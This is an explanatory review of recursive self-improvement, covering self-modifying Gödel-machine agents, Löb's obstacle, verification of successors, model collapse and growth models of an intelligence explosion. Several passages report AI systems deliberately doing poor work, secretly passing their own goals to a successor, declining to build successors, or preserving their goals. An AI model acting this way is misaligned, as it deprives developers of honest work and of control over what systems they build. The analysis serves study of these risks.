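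*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents learn from one another across lineages. Earlier systems usually showed an agent one of its own failures and asked it to correct the cause. The Mendel version can also show an agent its results on two tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. Suppose one failed task depends on parts A to E of an agent, and another depends on parts D to H. If a single defect caused both failures, it must be in D or E, so there are two parts to check instead of five. An agent from a weak lineage can also be useful without having descendants, because a stronger agent can study how it solved a particular problem.

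With these changes, an agent using the openly available model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot. Liu and colleagues then used the same harness, the software around the model, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9%. Refining the harness alone can therefore bring large gains. But Polyglot can't show whether such gains would continue, because an agent at 93.3% can gain at most 6.7 more points.

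Liu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, comparing results makes an agent more likely to find the right repair. Each part of the agent is either right or wrong, and the agent succeeds at a task if all the parts the task needs are right. Suppose 20 parts out of 100 are wrong and each task needs five parts chosen at random. The agent succeeds about 33% of the time. Correcting ten of the faulty parts raises this to 59%, and correcting the rest raises it to 100%. The model has no local peaks, because correcting a part never does harm, whatever the state of the others. The proof supports the claim that comparing results improves diagnosis, but it doesn't show that refinement would succeed where parts have to change together.

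The Darwin, Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines all leave the language model unchanged while they search. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what their system can achieve, and suggest letting future versions rewrite the code that trains the model. Their agents also could not change the rules for keeping an archive and choosing parents.

The parts of an AI system can depend on one another, as Zhang and colleagues found when they swapped the model. With the original tools, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% on SWE-bench, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 20.0%. With the evolved tools, it scored 59.5%, nearly ten points above the older model's 50.0%. A developer who had tested the newer model only with the original tools might have rejected it.

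Not every refinement transfers so well. The agent that evolved on Polyglot used the model o3-mini. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 33.3% and the original 32.0%, a difference of about three tasks in 225. They count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but such a small gain would also be expected if most of the improvements suited only o3-mini.

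### New weights from an old recipe

Developers can't refine a large language model by finding and correcting the wrong weights, because nobody knows in enough detail what each weight does. They usually make the next major model by training again. According to Genewein and colleagues, a model usually learns to predict human-produced data first, then goes through further stages, including practice on artificial tasks. The weights then stay fixed when people use the model. To train again, a developer can start from existing weights and repeat just the later stages, or start over with random weights.

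A training run that begins with random weights keeps none of the old model's weights, but it can keep most of the design. It may reuse the training code, much of the data, the type of network and the order of the training stages. The new design is then a refinement of the old one, much as a baker improves a cake by adjusting the recipe and baking another.

The old model can also contribute to the recipe. Sunehag notes that current models help people write useful code and prepare training tasks for later models. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, reported 7.38 billion saved changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, as people and coding agents increasingly worked together. Some of the code on such sites becomes training data.

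Recipes can have local peaks too. Developers have spent years adjusting the standard recipe to suit transformers. A different type of network might do worse than a transformer under the same settings, like the new editing tool with the old instructions, but do better once developers had adjusted the rest of the recipe to suit it. They would have to pay for a series of disappointing experiments to find out.

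Genewein and colleagues distinguish *evolutions* of the current approach from *paradigm shifts*, such as a completely new type of network or training procedure. They report fairly broad agreement that the current approach can't reach human-level AI without additions they class as evolutions, such as better memory and the ability to keep learning after training. They expect paradigm shifts to come mainly when evolution reaches its limits, and think such shifts are nearly impossible to forecast. If refinement stalled, progress could still continue, but past trends would be little help in predicting when someone would find a new approach or how good it would be.

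### Progress without a new design

An AI system can also become more capable while its design stays the same. Genewein and colleagues divide recursive improvement into three routes, which they compare to three kinds of human evolution:

| Route | What improves | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Code, network types, training methods, chips | Genes |
| Data | Stored results that save later effort, such as tools, proofs, notes and training examples | Culture |
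| Cooperation | Division of labour among specialised agents | Economic specialisation |

Their example of the data route is AlphaZero, a program that, like AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. It reached superhuman play in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi while its design stayed fixed. The design didn't have to beat an earlier one, because each round of play produced better data for the next.

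As an example of cooperation, Genewein and colleagues give Einstein, who couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food, even with every scientific book available. Specialised AI agents might likewise do the same work with fewer resources and use the savings to support more agents, which could then specialise further. The evidence for this route is weaker. Genewein and colleagues note that today's groups of agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation, and they think it is unclear how important cooperation will be.

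In the recent past, humans advanced mainly through culture and cooperation, because genes change slowly. AI systems can change their own code quickly, so Genewein and colleagues think designs could matter much more for them. Progress on one route can also make up for failure on another. A laboratory whose new network design fails could still build a system that beats its last one by training the old design on better data.

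### The cost of switching designs

A design made from scratch may be better and still not be worth adopting, because other programs may rely on exactly how the old component responds. A chess analysis program, for example, might rely on a particular library of chess routines. Refinement can keep those responses unchanged, but a replacement has to reproduce them.

Sunehag works out how much work it takes to keep or replace a component that must give a long list of particular responses, with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Keeping the old component takes a fixed amount of work however long the list is, and so does switching to a new one without preserving the responses. Switching to a new one that preserves them all takes work proportional to the length of the list, because something has to write each response into the new component.

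A pattern doesn't always solve the problem. Sunehag constructs a list that a short program could generate, given enough time. But if each answer has to come quickly, any replacement that works alone still has to store at least one bit for every two responses.

This work can be avoided if the old responses remain available. A small *adapter*, software that passes requests to the old store, can then keep other programs working without copying anything. The new design would still depend on part of the old one, though, so it wouldn't be a completely fresh start.

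Suppose a new component saves 10 units of work on every task, but switching to it takes a million units. It takes 100,000 tasks to make up that work. If a better component replaces it after 50,000 tasks, the first switch has lost half a million units. A lineage that improves quickly has less time to make up the work spent on each switch, which favours refinement or waiting for a larger improvement.

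AI may also make it easier to switch designs. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements includes moving Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. If AI systems can do this kind of work cheaply and reliably, developers will have less reason to keep an old design just because other software depends on it.

### Every step or only the best

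A lineage with an archive doesn't need every system to beat its parent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a new agent only had to run and still be able to edit code to enter the archive. About half of the agents in the full SWE-bench run did, and the system discarded the rest. The best score in the archive could never fall, because worse agents didn't replace better ones. Progress still required a new agent to beat that score occasionally.

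Each new record can take more attempts than the last, however. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-four chance of setting the first record, and the chance halves after each record. The first record then takes four attempts on average, the second eight and the third 16, and the first ten take an average of 4,092 in total. The record keeps rising under this rule, but progress would run away only if successors made attempts much faster, improved their odds or found larger gains.

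The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine without an archive was close to a single program that overwrites itself, for which a bad change is hard to recover from. Its SWE-bench score rose only from 20% to 23% in 80 rounds, even though it could return to its last working agent if a change destroyed its ability to edit code.

AI companies can keep their old models, but they can't explore as freely as a search over small programs can. A company that can afford only a few full-scale training runs a year can't try 80 large models and build on the promising failures. It has to explore mostly with smaller models and hope the results carry over. A company also has little reason to release a model that is worse in every respect than its predecessor. The public could therefore see every new model beat the last, even if most of the designs the company tried in between were worse.

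## Whether a system can verify a better successor and would want one

The agents in an archive-based search could improve because researchers tested every new version and threw out the broken ones. A lineage needs selection as well as invention, so someone or something has to tell the better designs from the worse ones and want to use the better ones.

### Why invention is not enough

Suppose one in ten of the designs an AI system proposes gains 10 points on some measure of ability, and the other nine each lose 5. A lineage that adopted every proposal would lose 3.5 points per generation on average. With a perfect test to reject the worse designs, it would gain 10 points per generation, but real tests make mistakes. In every row of the table, the test passes 90% of the better designs.

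| Share of proposals that are better | Share of worse designs that pass | Average change per adopted design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | +2.5 points |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | −3.75 points |

The first and last rows use the same test. It is good enough when improvements are common, but it makes the lineage worse when they are rare, because most of the designs that pass then do so by mistake. So if good ideas get harder to find, a lineage needs better tests to keep improving. Adding a second, equally accurate test whose mistakes are independent of the first one's would bring the last row back up to a gain of 1.75 points.

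*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that current AI has made this problem more pressing. Language models can easily propose code, proofs and network designs, so the bottleneck is now deciding which proposals are good.

### The Gödel machine

A proof that a change is beneficial would remove the mistakes altogether, as long as the assumptions behind the proof are true. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that works this way. It starts with three things:

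- **A utility function**, which measures success. Typically this is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life, u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)], where r is the reward at each time step and T is the last step.
- **Software in two parts.** One part deals with the outside world, perhaps badly. The other searches for proofs.
- **Axioms** that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, whatever people know about its environment, and the rewards and costs of its actions, including the cost of searching for proofs.

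The proof searcher writes a candidate program that would change the machine's code. It then looks for a proof that running this program now would bring higher utility than leaving the code alone. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the program, which may rewrite any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

A rewrite has to beat "leaving the code alone", and the value of that option includes any better rewrite the machine would find by continuing to search. Take a machine that earns 1 unit of reward per step, has 1,000 steps left, and would find a rewrite worth 4 units per step if it searched for another 100. Continuing to search is worth 100 + 3,600 = 3,700 units. A rewrite that doubled the reward immediately but deleted the proof searcher would be worth only 2,000, so the machine could not prove that it was an improvement. If the rewrite kept the searcher, it would be worth 200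 + 3,600 = 3,800, and the machine could accept it. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine never gets stuck at a local peak, relative to its utility function, its axioms and the way it began its search.

The guarantee is only useful for changes the machine can prove beneficial. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to pass up some real improvements. A realistic machine would also miss every improvement whose proof was too long for it to find.

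That second limit rules out most of what AI developers do. A machine might well prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results in fewer steps. To prove that a new training method is better, it would need axioms about the tasks the trained model will face, and then have to work out how a network with billions of weights would behave on them. Nobody can do this even for existing models. Schmidhuber replies that if a change has no proof of its usefulness, humans can't do much either. This is true if the aim is certainty, but engineers routinely adopt changes because experiments support them, and a machine that required proof would reject nearly all of those changes.

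### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Using proof to verify a successor raises another difficulty when the successor also relies on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes the problem. Suppose a builder acts only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms.

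1. The builder can't check the successor's actions one by one in advance, because a more capable system will think of things that the builder hasn't.
2. It therefore needs a general argument: the successor will do only what T proves to be safe, so whatever it does will be safe.
3. That argument depends on the claim "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe", for every action the successor might take.
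4. Löb's theorem states that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T can already prove P itself.
5. So the builder can prove the claim only for actions that it could already have proved safe directly, and the general argument fails.

The reason is clearer if P is the statement 0 = 1. If a set of axioms could prove that everything provable from it is true, it could prove that any proof of 0 = 1 would be correct. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove 0 = 1 itself, so only an inconsistent set of axioms can prove its own soundness. T may be perfectly reliable, but the builder can't establish this using T alone.

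The builder could use stronger axioms than its successor. If it adds to T the axiom that everything T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T. That successor can't approve another system that uses T, though, so it has to build one with weaker axioms still. If a builder began with 100 of these extra layers of trust, each generation would use one up, and none would be left after 100 generations. Alexander's proof about lone creators similarly relies on a quantity that has to fall at every step and can't fall forever. The later systems might still be faster and more inventive than the earlier ones, but they would lose the ability to approve successors.

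Some changes avoid the problem. If a builder can show that a new version will do exactly what the old one would have done, only sooner, it doesn't have to trust any new reasoning. But a lineage made up only of such changes would produce at most a speed explosion.

### Ways round the obstacle

One proposal is to find a form of self-trust that Löb's theorem doesn't forbid. Such self-trust has its own risks, as Yudkowsky showed with his procrastination paradox. In it, an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it today. Because every version trusts the next in this way, the button never gets pressed.

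A developer could instead have every system in the lineage submit its proofs to the same simple, external checker, which the developer trusts for independent reasons. The systems could change in every other respect, and none would have to prove that its own axioms were sound. But the standard of proof would never improve, and the systems couldn't make changes that failed to meet it.

The approach with the most recent results uses probability instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. It studies when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no wish to modify itself. In the simplest case, the agent chooses a plan in advance, with a response to every possible observation. If only the agent's outward behaviour affects the outcome, any plan that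 involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent gains nothing by changing itself.

Demski and his co-authors find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already planned everything has no later self to trust. In a more realistic version, the agent decides as it goes and can't predict its later choices. The proof then needs strong assumptions: that each self-modification can change only one response, and that the agent can estimate the value of its future choices about as well as if it knew what they were. Demski and his co-authors compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They present their results as sketches and expect even the improved versions they hope for to be "woefully unrealistic".

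These theorems also cover only agents that are content to keep their present way of making decisions. An agent could satisfy all of them and still be unable to tell whether a new, more capable design was worth building, which is the question a lineage faces.

### Training on one's own output

Developers test their systems instead of proving things about them, and testing requires a standard. Zenil and his co-authors first made their argument about this in January 2026. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. If a successor trains only to match those probabilities, its average loss is

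H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where Q is the old model's distribution and R is the successor's. The first term is the unpredictability of the old model's output, which the successor can't change. The second measures how far R differs from Q, and it is zero only when they are the same. The best possible successor by this standard is therefore an exact copy.

In practice, the successor learns from a limited sample, so its answers drift from its predecessor's. For example, a model might answer a yes-or-no question correctly 30% of the time. Its successor trains on ten of those answers and copies whatever proportion of them is correct, and each later model does the same with the answers of the one before it. On average, each generation loses a tenth of the remaining variety, measured by the chance that two of a model's answers differ. Eventually every answer is the same, with a 30% chance of being right and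 a 70% chance of being wrong, because nothing in the process favours correct answers.

Outside data can correct the drift even if its share of the training keeps falling, as long as it doesn't fall too fast. If outside data makes up a half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on, only a tenth of the original error remains after nine updates, and the error keeps shrinking towards zero. If the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, about half of the error never goes away. Zenil and colleagues use this result to correct the stronger claim that a self-training system always needs some minimum proportion of outside data. But even when the correction works, the model only comes to match the outside data. To do better than that data, the lineage needs a way to judge which of two answers is better.

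The mathematics supports only the conclusion that generating text and retraining on it is not in itself self-improvement. The paper's subtitle goes further, claiming that self-improvement and the singularity are "not near" without symbolic model synthesis, which means building explicit programs, equations or other mechanisms and testing them. But Zenil and colleagues define it so broadly that an ordinary neural network would qualify if it wrote programs, ran them and revised them when they failed. They also say that leading developers have already moved in this direction. The argument therefore counts against a kind of lineage that few developers are trying to build.

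### The introspection threshold

In July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang proposed a more demanding requirement in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They took their idea from John von Neumann, who wondered in the late 1940s why machines usually make things simpler than themselves while living organisms can have more complex descendants. He suspected that machines below a critical size would make less complex machines, but that those above it could make machines more complex than themselves, and the process could become "explosive".

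Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine contains a constructor that can build any machine from a description, a copier that duplicates the description, and a controller that runs the other two in order. The machine builds an offspring from its own description, then gives it a copy of that description. Changes to the description pass to later generations, so the lineage can evolve.

For AI, the proposal replaces self-reproduction with *introspection*, a program's ability to simulate its own operation. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that programs can have access to their own code. A program can therefore simulate itself for a limited number of steps, score the result and rewrite its code accordingly. The new version then does the same. According to the *introspection threshold* conjecture, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this structure.

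Zhang and colleagues present this as a conjecture about a formal model, and only as a necessary condition. A system above the threshold could still get worse if it scored itself inaccurately, and they prove that no procedure can decide for every program whether a change improves it. They find that current language models have "quasi-introspection". The models can monitor and predict some of their own behaviour, but there is no evidence that they can fully access their own workings or have the authority to change them.

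How much the conjecture matters for AI development depends on what counts as the system. A laboratory already has its model's weights and training code, so it can learn what a change does by applying it to a copy and running tests. An AI agent with the same files and enough computing power could do the same without understanding itself any better than an outsider would. If testing copies counts as introspection, whether a system crosses the threshold depends largely on what access developers give it. Otherwise, a lineage might improve without crossing the threshold, as biological lineages did for billions of years before any organism could model its own mind.

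### Tasks that come with a check

The best reply to both arguments is that some tasks have a test of success that doesn't depend on the model. In chess or Go, a program can generate all its own games because the rules determine who won. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof however confident the model is. Timing a program can show whether it is faster, as claimed. Zenil and colleagues accept all three as real sources of improvement, even when humans supply almost none of the material. The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding tests also provided this kind of independent check.

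The evidence is less encouraging when models have to judge themselves. Zhang and colleagues review experiments in which language models criticised and revised their own answers, and the gains usually stopped after a few rounds. A 2024 study by Huang and colleagues found that without outside feedback, models often failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Today's models are much stronger than those tested, so they may be better judges.

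Using another model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Zenil and colleagues had 26 versions of language models predict sequences of digits, and measured how each one's predictions departed from what a set of simple programs could produce. The departures correlated at 0.47 between models from the same family and 0.29 between models from different families. This comparison was exploratory, chosen after an earlier one found no family effect. If the pattern is real, a second test by a model from the same family would add less protection than the earlier calculation for independent tests suggests.

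Even an objective test can measure the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues found that the coding agent with the best score isn't always the one with the most potential for further improvement. A lineage of systems that is getting better at AI research will also outgrow its tests. The recent Red Queen Gödel Machine addresses this by improving its evaluators alongside its agents, in stages that keep the standard stable for a while. But somebody still has to judge whether a new evaluator is better than the old one. A developer could check which evaluator would have picked the research ideas that later succeeded, but would have to wait for those results.

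With automatic checks, a lineage of AI systems could plausibly improve a long way in programming, mathematics and the parts of AI research that have quick, measurable results. These checks help much less with choosing research directions or judging whether a successor will behave well in untested situations.

### Whether a system would want a successor

A system that could build and recognise a better successor might still decline to build it. Chalmers counts unwillingness as a defeater in his argument, so the failure of an intelligence explosion for this reason would not refute his premises.

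Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with goals would usually want to improve themselves. Such a system chooses actions that serve its goal, and improving its own software is an unusually good action because the benefits last. Better software would help a chess program win more games and a theorem prover prove more theorems, so almost any goal gives a system a reason to improve itself. The reasoning is strongest for long-term goals. A system that only wants to finish a report by five o'clock has little use for a successor that will be ready next month.

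Omohundro also argued that such systems would try to keep their goals unchanged, since a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib used this kind of concern to argue that an AI system might decline to build a more capable successor. People worry about building an AI more capable than themselves because they don't know how to make sure it shares their goals, and an AI system would face the same problem with its successor.

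One calculation can compare these arguments. Suppose a system expects to achieve 1 unit of its goal by itself, while a successor with the same goal would achieve 10. If a successor with different goals would achieve nothing, the system should build one whenever the chance that it will share the system's goal is above 10%. If a successor with different goals would do 20 units of damage, that chance must be above 70%. Omohundro's conclusion follows when the gains are large and goals are easy to pass on, and Salib's follows when a mistake would be disastrous and goals are hard to check.

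Salib's worry applies more to training new weights than to adding faster chips, better tools or more copies of a system. Those additions leave the weights unchanged, so the system's goals are fairly safe. A cautious system might therefore take part in a labour explosion but refuse to build anything smarter than itself. It might also become less cautious if it learned how to give a successor its own goals, and a system that was very good at AI research would be well placed to learn this.

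### When developers or competitors decide

Both arguments treat the decision as the AI system's own. At present, developers decide what to train, and models do much of the work because people ask them to. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did so after a single prompt, and tried various improvements when he asked for a better model. The new model was far weaker than the system that built it, so this example provides little evidence of how a system would respond to the prospect of being replaced.

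If a model did refuse, its developer could retrain it or give the work to another model. One refusal would end a lineage only if no other system could do the job. If each of five laboratories had an independent 80% chance of ending up with an unwilling model, the chance that all five would is about 33%. With 20 laboratories, it would be about 1%. Refusals might not be independent, though, since every sufficiently capable system could accept the same good argument against building a successor.

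Secret resistance would be harder to deal with. A reluctant model could do poor work on purpose, or help build the successor while trying to give it the model's own goals. In the second case, the lineage would continue, but under the influence of a system whose aims the developer hadn't chosen. Human approval may be a weak safeguard. Conitzer points out that judges seldom overrule even fairly simple software that labels a defendant high-risk, and he expects people to find it harder still to resist a superhuman AI arguing that its successor is safe.

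Developers can be unwilling too. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group asked to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. Everyone in the group was sceptical, and one person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. Yet several companies are pursuing it, and a developer who would rather nobody pursued it may still go ahead if a competitor is going to.

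Conitzer models this choice as a game between two parties. Starting the process gives the party that starts it a benefit of 1 and causes both parties an expected harm of r. He considers two extremes. In one, the harms add up, so two processes do twice the damage. In the other, the danger is a single catastrophe, and a second process adds nothing to the danger. The table shows the resulting outcomes.

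| Expected harm | If harms add up | If there is one shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Both start, though both would prefer that neither did | Both start, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Each starts if it expects the other to, and otherwise holds back |

The middle case, with added harms, is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each party does better by starting, whether or not the other does, so a promise to hold back is worth little unless someone can enforce it. The last case, with a shared catastrophe, is a Stag Hunt, a game in which both do best by cooperating but neither wants to cooperate alone. If the other party will start anyway, holding back gives up the benefit without removing the danger.

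Conitzer expects the truth to lie between the two extremes, and notes that most people at the October event would have put the harm well above 1. If they are right and the danger is mainly shared, neither party has to give up an advantage to stop, and each needs only good evidence that the other has stopped too.

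## How large and how fast the gains must be

Even if developers can recognise better systems and want to build them, progress may level off or continue at an ordinary pace. Whether it runs away depends on how much each improvement adds to the ability to make the next one, and on how long the next one takes.

### Returns on reinvestment

An AI system that does research can use its thinking to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, each of which lets it do more thinking. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) called the returns on this reinvestment the key issue in the debate.

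His first illustration was the nuclear chain reaction that Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. If k is the average number of new neutrons for each old one, the reaction dies away when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. In Chicago, k was 1.0006, so the number of neutrons took about 1,150 generations to double. Each doubling took two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

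Yudkowsky's uranium example shows that the same return can produce slow or violent growth, depending on how soon it arrives, though he didn't claim that AI resembles uranium.

He then described three views of the returns. In the most pessimistic view, progress stalls because many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance. Suppose an AI system that does w units of work gets back log(w) units. With base-2 logarithms, 1,024 units of work yield 10 more. Reinvesting those 10 raises the yield only to 10.014, and further rounds add almost nothing.

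A middle view, which Yudkowsky attributes roughly to Hanson, is that AI might gradually raise the world economy's growth rate without any single system making much difference. The view is based on past growth, which has stayed roughly exponential while inventive people have reinvested their discoveries for decades.

Yudkowsky's case for an explosion relies partly on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which he takes as evidence against each gain in intelligence requiring exponentially more effort than the last. He adds that people have never been able to use discoveries such as farming, science and computers to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI system could redesign itself.

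This is reasonable evidence against steeply diminishing returns between apes and humans, since natural selection was no more capable at the end than at the beginning. It is weaker evidence about returns above the human level. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger as human societies grew more complicated, in which case the later gains took more selection pressure than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky himself calls this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

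### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the same question as an equation:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

*Optimisation power* is the design effort that people and machines put into improving the system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is how much of this effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though perhaps fairly slowly.

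To get faster growth, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence, so each further unit of intelligence is half as hard to gain when the system is twice as intelligent. Thorstad reports that intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if people alone would have doubled the system's intelligence every 18 months, and the system initially contributes as much effort as they do. Total effort is then proportional to 1 + I, with I starting at 1, and I grows at a rate proportional to I(1 + I).

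| Intelligence compared with the start | Time taken |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 months |
| 4 times | 12.2 months |
| 10 times | 15.5 months |
| 100 times | 17.7 months |
| Above every finite level | 18 months |

Bostrom supported the claim that recalcitrance falls by pointing to Moore's law combined with advances in software. If capacity doubled every 18 months while effort stayed about the same, each extra unit of capacity must have become easier to add. Thorstad replies that effort did not stay the same, since Bloom and colleagues found that it rose eighteen-fold for chips. He also denies that intelligence grows as fast as hardware. He argues that, with both corrections, recalcitrance has been rising and Bostrom's model doesn't even produce exponential growth.

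The correction about effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. Chip density rose by a factor of about three million while the effort behind each doubling rose by a factor of eighteen, so the effort per extra unit of density still fell by a factor of about 170,000. If intelligence rose in proportion to density and AI systems did the research, Bostrom's equation would still give singular growth.

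Thorstad's objection therefore depends mainly on his claim that each doubling of density adds only a fixed amount of intelligence. If that is true, the effort per unit of intelligence rose eighteen-fold, and he is right that growth would be slower than exponential. Chips are also a poor guide to how hard it is to find better AI software, which more recent models are meant to describe.

### A model with crowding and harder ideas

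*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) begins with an example in which AI systems can do all of the research on AI software and the number of computers stays fixed. At first the computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers.

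Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last. If the second takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third then takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. But if each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last, the second takes three papers, which the two researchers finish in a month and a half. The doublings keep getting shorter, and infinitely many fit into eight months.

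The dividing line is a doubling in the number of papers, since the workforce doubles each time too.

Economists describe the same process with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In Ord's version,

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

The left side is the speed at which efficiency, A, is rising. On the right, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The other two symbols describe the obstacles:

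- λ (lambda) measures crowding. It is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last.

With a fixed number of human researchers, efficiency grows more slowly than exponentially, since β is above zero. AI researchers change this because their number depends on A. If the laboratory has computing power C, then L = CA, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. Putting this into the equation gives

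dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, growth depends on the exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential when p is 1, slower than exponential when p is below 1, and reaches infinity in a finite time when p is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Here are Eth and Davidson's two cases in these terms, and a third that adds crowding to the second.

| Case | λ | β | p | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
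|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers needed triple each time | 1 | 1.58 | 0.42 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 |
| Papers needed rise by half | 1 | 0.58 | 1.42 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 |
| Papers needed rise by half, with crowding | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 2, 2.1, 2.25, 2.4 |

In the last case, ideas get harder to find no faster than in the second, but the extra researchers get in each other's way, so progress gradually slows instead of exploding.

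Since p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, the condition for singular growth is the same as λ/β > 1. Eth and Davidson use this ratio, which they call r, or the returns to software research. It is the number of times that software doubles when the total research so far doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, which is a different number, although the two pass 1 together.)

The step L = CA assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates why this is implausible by noting that, in such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model.

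The model also treats λ as constant, however large the workforce becomes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because research can't be split into an unlimited number of useful parallel tasks. A value of λ that fits a field growing from 1,000 to 10,000 researchers may not fit millions of AI systems. In the second case in the table, growth would stop accelerating once λ fell to 0.58. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but the argument makes past data a less reliable guide to when it would happen.

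### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all of the research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson report a typical improvement of 28% a year on problems with large amounts of data. The number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. They advise treating this figure with great caution.

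| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, where the range for r includes both a fizzle and an explosion. They raise their estimate because these figures leave out some sources of progress. Better ways of using a finished model multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. Gaining new abilities, as opposed to achieving old ones with less compute, might double it again. Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4, but both adjustments are judgements, and without them the evidence for an r above 1 is much weaker.

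*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that existing estimates give substantial probability to values above 1, but objects that they rely on weak data and on models that describe the research process poorly. For example, the number of researchers in a field is only a rough measure of research effort, because their ability and equipment also change. The post recommends targeted experiments as the best way to make progress.

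Small differences in r matter a great deal over several doublings. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Progress is slowing when r is 0.7, yet the software still improves about thirty-fold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this with the current yearly growth in the capacity of leading AI systems. The improvement would also come when the systems could already do all of the research.

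The acceleration can continue even if software gains alone are too small to sustain it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another, along with an economy whose rising output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

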